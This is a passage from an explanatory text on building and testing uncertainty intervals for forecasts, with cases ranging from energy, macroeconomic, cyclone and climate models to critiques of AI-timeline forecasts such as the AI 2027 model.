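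Kaack and colleagues mention that some analysts treat ±20% as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a five-year forecast. Past forecast errors imply about ±10% for petroleum consumption, so ±20% is about twice as wide as it should be. For the oil price, they imply a range from 57% below the forecast to 135% above it, so ±20% is far too narrow.

The comparison with the scenarios covers at most 11 outlooks, and their errors are not independent because a surprise such as the shale boom affects many outlooks at once. Kaack and colleagues treated the scores as independent in their significance tests, so the advantage of the past-error method is less certain than the tests imply. But dependence alone is unlikely to explain coverage as low as 14%.

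Past errors have also worked for shorter-term forecasts of oil prices. *Forecasting crude oil futures price with energy uncertainty* reports 95% intervals that contained about 94.5% of outcomes one month ahead and 92.5% three months ahead. The errors came from the same data used to fit the models. Models usually fit such data better than new data, which may be why coverage fell slightly short of 95%.

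### Growth and inflation in the G7

Few economic forecasts come with a full record of their errors, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published forecasts for most countries since 1990. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) used these forecasts to make intervals for growth and inflation in seven large economies in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*. They found that the central banks of Canada, France and Germany gave no measure of uncertainty with the forecasts in their main reports.

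The method ranks the absolute errors from the last 11 years from smallest to largest. The ninth gives an 80% interval and the sixth gives a 50% interval. Suppose the errors for growth, in percentage points, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 2.5 and 7.0, with the 7.0 from a pandemic year. A growth forecast of 1.5% would then have an 80% interval of 1.5% ± 1.4 percentage points.

A normal distribution based on the same 11 errors would give ±3.0, or ±1.4 without the pandemic year. One extreme year can double the width of an interval based on the standard deviation, but it hardly affects one based on ranks. Ignoring the signs of the errors also keeps the interval centred on the IMF's forecast. When Becker and colleagues kept the signs, the intervals sometimes lay almost entirely on one side of the forecast, and fewer outcomes fell inside them.

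Ranking the old errors makes coverage fall slightly short of 80%. If the next error is equally likely to take any place among the 11 old ones, the chance that it is no larger than the ninth smallest is 9/12, or 75%. In the years used to develop the method, 2001 to 2012, the 80% intervals covered between 73% and 76% of outcomes in five of the eight combinations of variable and lead time. In the other three, all forecasts for the following year, they covered between 64% and 67%.

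Becker and colleagues then tested the method on 2013 to 2023, without using those years to choose any settings. Overall coverage was close to the stated levels. They also used the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end. On this score, the IMF-based intervals did better than three statistical models for growth and about as well for inflation.

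Coverage was worse from 2020 to 2023. It fell below the stated level for every method and was clearly lowest for the IMF-based intervals. The IMF-based intervals for inflation were already narrow, and they widened slowly when inflation rose sharply in 2022. Slow widening had helped with growth, because the huge error of 2020 was followed by moderate ones. No rule for updating the intervals would have identified in advance which shock was going to last.

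### Tropical cyclones

Past forecast errors can also be combined with an ensemble, so that the interval is wider when the members disagree. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) does this for 24-hour changes in storm strength. Its ensemble is five neural networks trained from different random starting points. Their inputs are measurements of each storm and its surroundings, and the text that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center write about it.

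For each past forecast, the researchers divided the error by the spread of the five networks. If 90% of these ratios are below 4, a new forecast with a spread of 5 knots gets a 90% interval of ±20 knots. Forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the researchers kept whole storms together when estimating the ratio and testing the intervals.

The 90% intervals contained 91.7% of the outcomes for wind speed and 91.6% for air pressure. Half of the wind intervals were more than 39 knots wide. But every method that Azizi and colleagues tried had coverage below 90% during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by about 30 knots or more in a day. For Hurricane Otis, which hit Acapulco in October 2023, the intervals contained most of the outcomes but missed the largest changes.

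Rare cases have little effect on overall coverage. If 5% of forecasts were for rapid intensification and the intervals contained only half of those outcomes, coverage of 94% on the rest would still give 91.8% overall. The spread of the networks did not solve this problem, since it helps only if the networks disagree more before storms they all forecast badly, which are the storms that matter most to people on the coast.

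The results also come from a retrospective test, which used reconstructed wind data and forecasters' texts that typically appeared three hours after the predictions' start time. A live system would have somewhat different errors and would need its own record of them.

### How much history is enough

The ranking argument gives a minimum length for the record. If the errors are interchangeable, the chance that the next one is larger than all n past errors is 1/(n + 1). A 90% interval therefore needs at least nine past errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. In practice, the record has to be longer because errors in neighbouring years often share a cause.

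The errors also have to come from forecasts made equally far ahead, as the two growth curves showed, and such errors accumulate slowly. Even with more than 30 years of outlooks, Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors for the shortest forecasts, 19 for forecasts 12 years ahead and only one for 21 years ahead, so they stopped at 12 years.

When the record of forecasts is short, past changes in the quantity itself may help set the scale. A normal distribution based on these changes was the best method for three of the energy quantities and the second best for eight. It requires a long series of outcomes but no old forecasts. It can be too wide, though, because a good forecast should miss by less than the quantity normally moves.

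Researchers can sometimes create a record of past errors by running a new model on old dates, as Almeida's team did with weather models. This is harder when the forecast includes human judgement. EIA's analysts cannot redo their 2005 adjustments without being influenced by what they now know about gas prices.

Even a long record of past errors does not guarantee that future errors will be similar. EIA changes its models, and laws, technology and markets change too, as the Dutch planning bureau found with export prices. Becker and colleagues have been publishing their intervals in real time since October 2023 and committed in advance to a method for evaluating them in 2029. That evaluation will include any shocks that occur before then, but five years will add only five annual errors for each country.

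## Adding differences in model structure to the interval

A model's past errors include the effects of flaws in its structure, but a new model has no past errors. Its forecaster can still account for other possible structures by coding the doubtful structural choices as switches and drawing their settings at random along with the inputs. The forecaster can also run several separate models, weight each model by how probable it is, or add a term for the model's own error.

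### A switch between two equations

The household equation makes electricity use rise in a straight line with cooling degree days. Suppose the forecaster thinks use may rise with their square instead:

y = 640 + 0.004 × (cooling degree days)² − 5 × (price in cents).

With 300 degree days and a price of 18 cents, both equations give 910 kilowatt-hours, so we can't tell from an ordinary July which one is right. With 400 degree days, the straight line gives 1,030 and the squared equation gives 1,190.

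To include both equations in the interval, the forecaster adds one step to the usual simulation. After drawing the degree days and the price, the forecaster picks one of the equations at random, here with equal probability, and runs it on those inputs.

In a very hot July, with a mean of 400 degree days and the same standard deviations as before (30 degree days and 2 cents), the 90% interval is about 970 to 1,090 for the straight line alone and 1,030 to 1,350 for the squared equation alone. With the switch, it is 980 to 1,315.

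The variance of the switched forecasts has two parts:

Var(y) = Σ pₛVₛ + Σ pₛ(mₛ − m)²

pₛ is the probability of structure S, mₛ and Vₛ are the mean and variance of its forecasts, and m is the overall mean. The first sum is the variance within models, which comes from the inputs, and the second is the variance between models. In the example, the variance is 1,396 for the straight line and about 9,300 for the squared equation, so the within-model part is about 5,360. Each model's mean is 80 away from the overall mean of 1,110, so the between-model part is 80² = 6,400. More than half of the total variance therefore comes from not knowing which equation is right, and perturbing the inputs of either equation alone would not capture it. At 300 degree days the between-model part almost disappears, because the two equations give nearly the same forecast.

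Climate modellers in Japan have built such switches into a large model. For each of the parts that represent clouds, rising air and vertical mixing, they used either the old version or the new one, which gave eight different models.

### Weighting models by probability

The switch needs a probability for each setting, and data can help to supply it. The general formula for averaging over models is

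p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, S) p(S|x),

where x now stands for everything the forecaster knows, including past data. The term p(y|x, S) is the forecast distribution if structure S is right, and p(S|x) is the probability of S given the data. By Bayes' theorem, p(S|x) is proportional to p(S) × p(x|S), the probability of S before seeing the data times the probability that S gave to the data.

Suppose the household used 990 kilowatt-hours in a July with 350 degree days and a price of 18 cents. The straight line would have predicted 970 and the squared equation 1,040, missing by 20 and 50. If residual noise is normal with a standard deviation of 40, p(x|S) is proportional to e^(−error²/3,200), which is 0.88 for the straight line and 0.46 for the squared equation. Equal starting probabilities would then become 66% and 34%. In a July with 300 degree days, they would have stayed at 50% each.

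The table shows how the forecast for the very hot July depends on this probability.

| Probability of the squared equation | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,030 | 37 | 970 to 1,090 |
| 5% | 1,038 | 55 | 970 to 1,115 |
| 34% | 1,084 | 99 | 975 to 1,290 |
| 50% | 1,110 | 108 | 980 to 1,315 |
| 100% | 1,190 | 97 | 1,030 to 1,350 |

At 5%, the squared equation raises the standard deviation by almost half but barely changes the interval. A 90% interval can therefore fail to show the effect of a structure that the forecaster thinks unlikely, even if ignoring it would be harmful.

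Draper applied the formula to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The night before, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The forecast temperature was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. A team led by the statistician Siddhartha Dalal later fitted a logistic regression to the data from those flights. Draper considered three curves for turning temperature into a probability, three ways of handling temperature in the equation (one left it out), and whether to include the pressure of a leak test. He chose six of the 18 combinations and gave them equal probabilities before using the data.

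| Structure | Average probability of O-ring erosion at 31°F | Probability of the structure, given the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 28% |
| Logit curve | 0.90 | 29% |
| Probit curve | 0.85 | 30% |
| Logit curve with pressure | 0.88 | 6% |
| Logit curve with temperature squared | 0.54 | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The five structures that include temperature fit the earlier flights about equally well but disagree at 31°F. The combined variance is 0.0473, of which 0.0338 is within structures and 0.0135 is between them. The 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.50 to 1 for the logistic regression alone. The extra uncertainty didn't weaken the case against launching, since every plausible structure implied a high risk.

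The statistician Michael Lavine objected that this method can understate uncertainty as data accumulate. If the shuttle had flown thousands of times above 53°F, the method would have given nearly all the probability to whichever structure fitted best in that range. The variance at 31°F would then have shrunk towards zero, although nobody would have learned anything about launches in the cold. Draper accepted that a longer record requires a finer set of alternative structures.

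### Ten models and one oil price

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under 12 scenarios, each with different assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. They described one of these, the "reference" scenario, as a plausible median case. They warned readers not to treat its results as a forecast, but their report concentrated on it.

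Under the reference scenario, the ten models gave an average price of about $39 a barrel for 1986. The differences between them implied 90% limits of $27 and $51, but the actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

The ten models produced an inadequate interval because they all received the same inputs. The forum had also run 11 other scenarios, and one of them resembled what happened. That scenario combined lower demand for oil, a technological breakthrough and more production capacity in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries.

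Draper recalculated the forecast with all 12 scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual conditions had to occur together. He weighted the ten models equally. The forum had not estimated how far the price might differ from a model's forecast even if the scenario and the model were right, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. He then drew 100,000 prices, which had a mean of $46 and a 90% interval from $20 to $92.

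The total variance is 895. Differences between scenarios account for 354 of it, differences between models within a scenario for 363, and the assumed error around each forecast for 178. The interval of $27 to $51 included only the differences between models under the reference scenario, which have a variance of about 64.

The actual price of $13 still fell just below the 1st percentile of $14. In the original analysis, it was more than three standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution would give a price that low about one chance in 1,700. Draper argues that decision makers who saw the wider distribution would have hedged more, and that all the information needed to produce it was available in 1980.

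But the bottom of the interval moved only from $27 to $20, while the top moved from $51 to $92. About half of the total variance comes from a single scenario with a probability of 4%. In that scenario OPEC cuts production, buyers hardly reduce their use as prices rise, and the average forecast is $121. The extra width therefore mostly covered higher prices, although the danger was a fall. This is hard to see from the standard deviation, which is about $30 and puts the actual price only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean.

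The models also contributed to the error. In the scenario that resembled what happened, their average forecast for 1986 was $29, more than twice the actual price, with a standard deviation of only $5. Varying the inputs more widely and using models that responded more strongly to falling demand would each have helped, but neither would have been enough alone.

### Where the weights come from

Draper chose the scenario weights and the 25% error by judgement. He tried other weights, giving the reference scenario between 20% and 49%, and reached similar conclusions. But none of these weights could give much probability to prices that hardly any of the forecasts came near.

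When Draper presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society in 1994, the statistician David Cox asked where such probabilities would come from and warned of "bogus quantification". Cox's 1988 report on the future of AIDS in England and Wales had shown the forecasts of 11 models and discussed their strengths and weaknesses without weighting them. Draper replied that a government dividing a limited budget between AIDS and other needs has to weigh the forecasts somehow. If statisticians stop at a chart of 11 curves, officials will weight them by intuition. Draper's argument is strong when someone has to choose one number, such as how many hospital beds to build. When readers face different decisions, they also need to see the separate forecasts.

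John Tukey, another statistician, pointed out that the weights also depend on how many similar models someone includes. Suppose one model has a standard deviation of 10 and three others have standard deviations of 1, all with the same central forecast. With equal weights, the combined standard deviation is 5.1. Adding nine more narrow models reduces it to 2.9, although nobody has learned anything new. Draper agreed that near-copies should share one model's weight. Tukey preferred to drop models that fit the data unreasonably badly and then report the widest interval among those left. His rule avoids probabilities, but one model with a very wide interval can make the result useless.

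Models that share assumptions can also make the same errors. Suppose ten models each have an error with a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from an assumption they all make. Their forecasts differ only because of the other 20, so the standard deviation between them is about 4.5. The average of the ten has an error with a standard deviation of √(80 + 2) = 9.1. A 90% interval based on the spread between the models would contain only 58% of outcomes, and adding more models of the same kind would not help. Climate scientists face this problem because research centres share code and data. Whether agreement between models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent they are, according to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*.

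### One climate model or many

Climate scientists can directly test whether different models give better intervals than one model with many settings. Research centres around the world run their own models under common conditions, producing a multi-model ensemble. Some centres also run a single model many times with different values for parameters such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain.

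Climate scientists compared the two kinds of ensemble with measurements of the recent climate. They tested the newest multi-model ensemble, which had 28 members, and its predecessors, along with six ensembles that each came from one centre's model. Five of the six had perturbed parameters, and the other was the Japanese set of eight models with switched parts. The test covered nine variables, including air temperature, rainfall, sea-level air pressure and several measures of radiation.

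For each place on the map, the researchers ranked the measurement among the ensemble's values. With 28 models there are 29 possible ranks, and if the measurement behaves like another member, each should occur over about 3.4% of the map. If the ensemble is too narrow, the measurement often lies above or below every member, so the lowest and highest ranks occur too often. The researchers added noise to the model values to allow for measurement errors. They also allowed for neighbouring places having similar climates, which leaves far fewer independent comparisons than points on the map.

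The multi-model ensembles passed the test on all nine variables and, if anything, were slightly too wide. All five perturbed-parameter ensembles were too narrow, though one only just failed. Typically, measurements over large areas of the world fell outside the ensemble's whole range. The ensemble of eight models with switched parts passed, but the test has less power with so few members.

An earlier comparison, with four of the perturbed-parameter ensembles, suggests why they failed. Air temperature and rainfall passed in three of the four, but sea-level pressure and the sunlight reflected from clear skies failed in all four. These two variables depend heavily on how the model moves air, while the modellers had mostly varied parameters that affect clouds. The two ensembles with 31 perturbed parameters failed on two and three variables, and those with 13 and 15 failed on six and eight. Some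 of the narrowness may therefore come from perturbing too few parameters, or from how the modellers chose the parameter values. The results don't show that every single-model ensemble must be too narrow.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the multi-model ensemble will be right about the climate in 2100. Modellers had already adjusted their models to match the present climate, so it is easier to reproduce than the future climate is to predict. Reconstructed ocean temperatures from the last ice age are a harder test, because conditions then were very different. Two multi-model ensembles passed that test too, but an ensemble of one model with varied parameters did less well.

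Seasonal forecasts also provide evidence for using multiple models, though it is weaker. Yan and Tang (2012) report that Francisco Doblas-Reyes and colleagues compared multiple models, perturbed parameters and random noise inside one model. The three methods complemented one another, but multiple models did best for forecasts less than five months ahead. In the weather forecasts for August 2022, too, the choice of model mattered far more than how the researchers perturbed it.

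### A term for the model's own error

Averaging assumes that one of the models on the list is right, but a forecaster can also treat a model as wrong and estimate by how much. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed writing each observation as

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where f is the model, ε is measurement error and δ(x), the model discrepancy, is the difference between reality and the best version of the model at inputs x. Nobody knows δ, so they gave it a probability distribution called a Gaussian process. Its values at similar inputs are likely to be similar, and its average before seeing any data is zero. The forecaster chooses how large and how smooth δ is likely to be, estimates θ and δ together from past data, and adds δ and its uncertainty to each new forecast.

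For the household, a simple version treats the missing humidity as a discrepancy instead of adding extra noise to the degree days. Unlike the interval based on a tuned σ, the resulting interval doesn't become too narrow when the weather forecast improves, because the discrepancy doesn't shrink with the input error.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what happens without δ, using a simulated machine that turns effort x into work y. The machine would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort without friction, but friction reduces the true output to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The model ignores friction and assumes y = βx, with β estimated from noisy measurements. The table gives the estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

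| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the estimates more certain but don't bring them to 0.65. With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the 90% interval for β is 0.55 to 0.59. Using that result to forecast the average output at an effort of 6 gives 3.43, with an interval of 3.31 to 3.54, but the true value is 3.0.

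In a second simulation, an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. O'Hagan took 91 measurements early in the warming, well before the peak, and fitted a model with a slightly wrong cooling curve. The estimated maximum temperature was 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the true maximum was 12.2.

Adding δ to the machine model made the interval for β much wider, though it still did not contain 0.65. Forecasts within the range of the data were accurate and improved with more measurements. Beyond that range, more data did not help, because many combinations of β and δ fit equally well. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.18 units of work, which the model matches with either a β of 0.65 and a δ of −0.12 or a β of 0.55 and a δ of 0.08. Far from the data, δ returns to its average of zero, so the forecast relies on the uncorrected model again. At an effort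 of 6, those two values of β would give 3.9 and 3.3.

The remedy is to know more about the error. Friction can only reduce output, and it matters little at low effort, so the modeller can require δ to be zero at zero effort and to fall as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter for the same machine only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To forecast outside the data, the modeller also has to know how the discrepancy behaves there, which is much harder. With the growth curves, for example, a δ learned in the first ten years, when the exponential was nearly right, would have been small and given little warning of the ceiling.

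The discrepancy also has no "true" value that a modeller could look up, and is a simple stand-in for a complicated difference, according to *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a guide for the mogp-emulator software. Oakley thinks the method can fully account for structural uncertainty, even with a single model, but only with suitable data. In medicine, for example, a researcher might estimate δ from patients' results in the first two years of treatment and use it to forecast the third and fourth. CERES had no outcome data when it started, so its developer would have had to choose the size of δ by hand, as he did with σ.

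### Noise inside a weather model

Weather forecasters can also add noise to the model while it runs. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each one changes in a series of short time steps. Many processes, such as individual clouds, are smaller than a box, so the model uses simplified formulas to estimate their combined effect on temperature, wind and humidity. Modellers call this effect the physical tendency, P. A popular scheme perturbs it at every step:

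P* = (1 + κξ)P,

where ξ is a random pattern that varies smoothly over space and time, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and κ sets the size of the noise. If the formulas warm a box by 0.4°C an hour and κ is 0.3, a ξ of 1 raises the warming to 0.52°C and a ξ of −1 cuts it to 0.28°C.

Tsyrulnikov, Astakhova and Gayfulin (2023), in *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction*, identify several weaknesses in this scheme. When the formulas produce no effect, the noise is zero, even if the model has missed a storm that is forming. The scheme also multiplies every variable in a column of air by the same number, so it assumes that errors in temperature, wind and humidity are perfectly correlated. And κξ has to stay between −1 and 1 to keep the tendency from changing sign, which limits how much spread the scheme can produce.

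Their alternative adds noise instead of multiplying by it. They draw the noise separately for each variable and scale it to the average size of the tendency in the surrounding area, so a box can receive noise even if its own tendency is zero. In tests with COSMO, a detailed regional weather model, the new scheme improved forecasts of temperature near the ground on several measures, including the CRPS and the match between spread and error. The gains for wind were smaller, and the results for rain were mixed.

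Other forecasters vary the parameters inside the simplified formulas. Tsyrulnikov and colleagues note that this uses expert knowledge and can produce plenty of spread, but covers only errors that those formulas can produce. Some of the parameters also have no counterpart in nature, so nobody can measure how uncertain they are.

Forecasters have to choose the size and pattern of the noise whichever scheme they use. For a version of COSMO with grid boxes 2.2 kilometres wide, an earlier team tuned the random patterns of the multiplying scheme to scales of about 500 kilometres in space and six hours in time. Those patterns are far larger than the clouds whose errors they are meant to represent, but smaller ones would have given the ensemble too little spread.

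## Forecasts of AI milestones, where there are no past errors to learn from

Weather forecasters can tune their perturbations against past errors because new outcomes arrive every day. Someone forecasting when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers has no past errors to use, because the event will happen only once. The inputs are also uncertain, and experts disagree about which equation applies.

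The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that described month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The scenario came with a simulation of when "superhuman coders" would arrive, meaning AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. A computational physicist who writes as titotal took the code apart. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explains two methods. The simpler one relies on time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Each run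 of the simulation works as follows:

1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025.
2. Draw the time the horizon takes to double. The median is 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Pick a growth curve. There is roughly a 40% chance that the doubling time stays constant (exponential growth) and a 40% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth). The rest goes to slower growth.
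4. Draw the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, put it at about 10 years, and the other, Nikola Jurkovic, at 1.5 months.
5. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then shorten the total because AI will speed up the research.

The forecasters chose the medians and ranges by judgement, using METR's data as a guide. The simulation drew from log-normal distributions, and running it many times gave a range of dates.

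The growth curve has a large effect on those dates. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

months. Counting 167 working hours a month, it takes 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and 16.3 to reach Lifland's. The table uses T = 4.5 and leaves out step 5.

| α | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold | Months until the horizon is infinite |
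|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That adds 28 months under exponential growth, but only 8 months when α is 10%.

The second method, which the forecasters preferred, has more stages. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds several gaps, such as the time needed to handle larger codebases. The forecasters guessed the length of each gap and drew it from a log-normal distribution too.

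### What titotal objected to

titotal's main objection is that the superexponential curve largely decides the answer. Its horizon becomes infinite after T/α months, whatever the starting point and the threshold. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters gave few reasons for this particular curve, and one of their arguments pointed towards slower growth if it was valid at all.

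The original simulation also held the starting horizon and α fixed in every run. As the table shows, moving α from 5% to 15% would move Lifland's date by almost two years. The interval was still wide, because varying the doubling time alone across its range changes the 37 months in the table to anywhere from 21 to 74. But readers couldn't tell from the interval how much the forecast depended on setting α to 10%.

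titotal also ran the model backwards, a test that needs no past forecasts. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3% to 30%.

Testing an input over the wrong range can give false reassurance, as it did in the RE-Bench stage. The best humans score about 1.5, and the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve that levelled off at 2.0. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But all of these are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the human score. The simulation did not use the fitted curve, because the forecasters entered their own dates for this stage, though Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" those dates.

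METR had only 11 data points, too few to choose between curves that diverge later, like the two growth curves discussed earlier. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data. Five reached Lifland's threshold between mid-2026 and 2035, and one never reached it.

### The reply

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and he accepted several points. He agreed to drop the argument that pointed the wrong way and to correct the account of RE-Bench. People had been using a widely shared graph to compare new AI models with the forecast, but the graph had not come from the simulation. After comparing it with real runs of the simulation, Lifland agreed that it was not representative.

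A revised version of the model appeared in June 2025, while titotal was finishing the article. It gave α a distribution and moved Lifland's median for superhuman coders to 2030 under his preferred method. But it also raised the probability that growth would become superexponential at some point to about 90%. Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method, and his group went on to build more models of a similar kind.

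The AI 2027 model's median for superhuman coders was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown errors. In August 2026 he wrote on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, that 2030 looked more right.

### How the forecasts have moved

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

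In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model but get different dates, for reasons Lifland gave in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog. Kokotajlo's median for the current doubling time was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5, which moves the date from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the time horizon an automated coder would need was 1 year and Lifland's was 125 years, which moves the date to December 2029. Together, these two hand-chosen medians account for 18 months of difference. A year earlier, Lifland had required only 10 years for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone.

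In August 2026 the group added two ways of setting the date that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the AI Futures Project authors preferred, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the growth would take 44 months.

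All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen those of a simplified uplift model. Brendan Halstead, another author, felt that the model was too confident and adjusted its forecast by hand, making the kind of correction that a discrepancy term makes in a formula. Halstead lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

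Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

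This was one of the few chances to check such a model against something close to an outcome, and the estimate fell outside the model's central 90% range. The test is imperfect because METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company. The authors looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

They also reused the old model by keeping only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Filtering runs is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it relies on the far tail of hand-chosen distributions and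 keeps the structure that may have caused the miss.

By November 2026, all of the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, disagrees in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026). He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. Going from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts in every field may depend on collecting data in those fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. No distribution for the speed-up can settle this dispute, which is about what the speed-up leads to.

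Forecasters who set ranges directly by judgement have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI would have by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within two months METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. Over the remaining 11 months, that would grow to almost 40 hours at the average doubling time since 2019, or about 70 at the faster rate since 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated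 it, and mostly only company leaders overestimated it.

### A yes-or-no question with six uncertain inputs

A month earlier, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, had instead asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

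His model has two conditions, and an explosion requires both:

efficiency returns = g / r > 1

capability returns = k × s × h / ((1 − e) × r) > 1

The table defines the letters. Growth rates are on a natural logarithmic scale, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The last column gives each input's first-order index for the yes-or-no answer.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | Share of uncertainty |
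|---|---|---|---|---|
| g: growth in AI research output per unit of computing power | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal | 45% |
| r: growth in research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 11% |
| k: how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 2% |
| e: how easily one research task can replace another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 2% |
| s: share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 1% |
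| h: growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal | 0% |

The first condition concerns how much computing power AI needs to do research tasks, and the second how many of them it can do. If AI needs less computing power per task but still can't do some tasks, the humans who do them limit progress. If it can do more tasks but needs as much computing power for each, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more work. With the baseline inputs, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 and the capability returns are about 3.5, so both conditions hold, the first only narrowly.

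Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% "is not the probability of an SIE" (a software intelligence explosion), because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence. He considers it a more robust result that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of draws.

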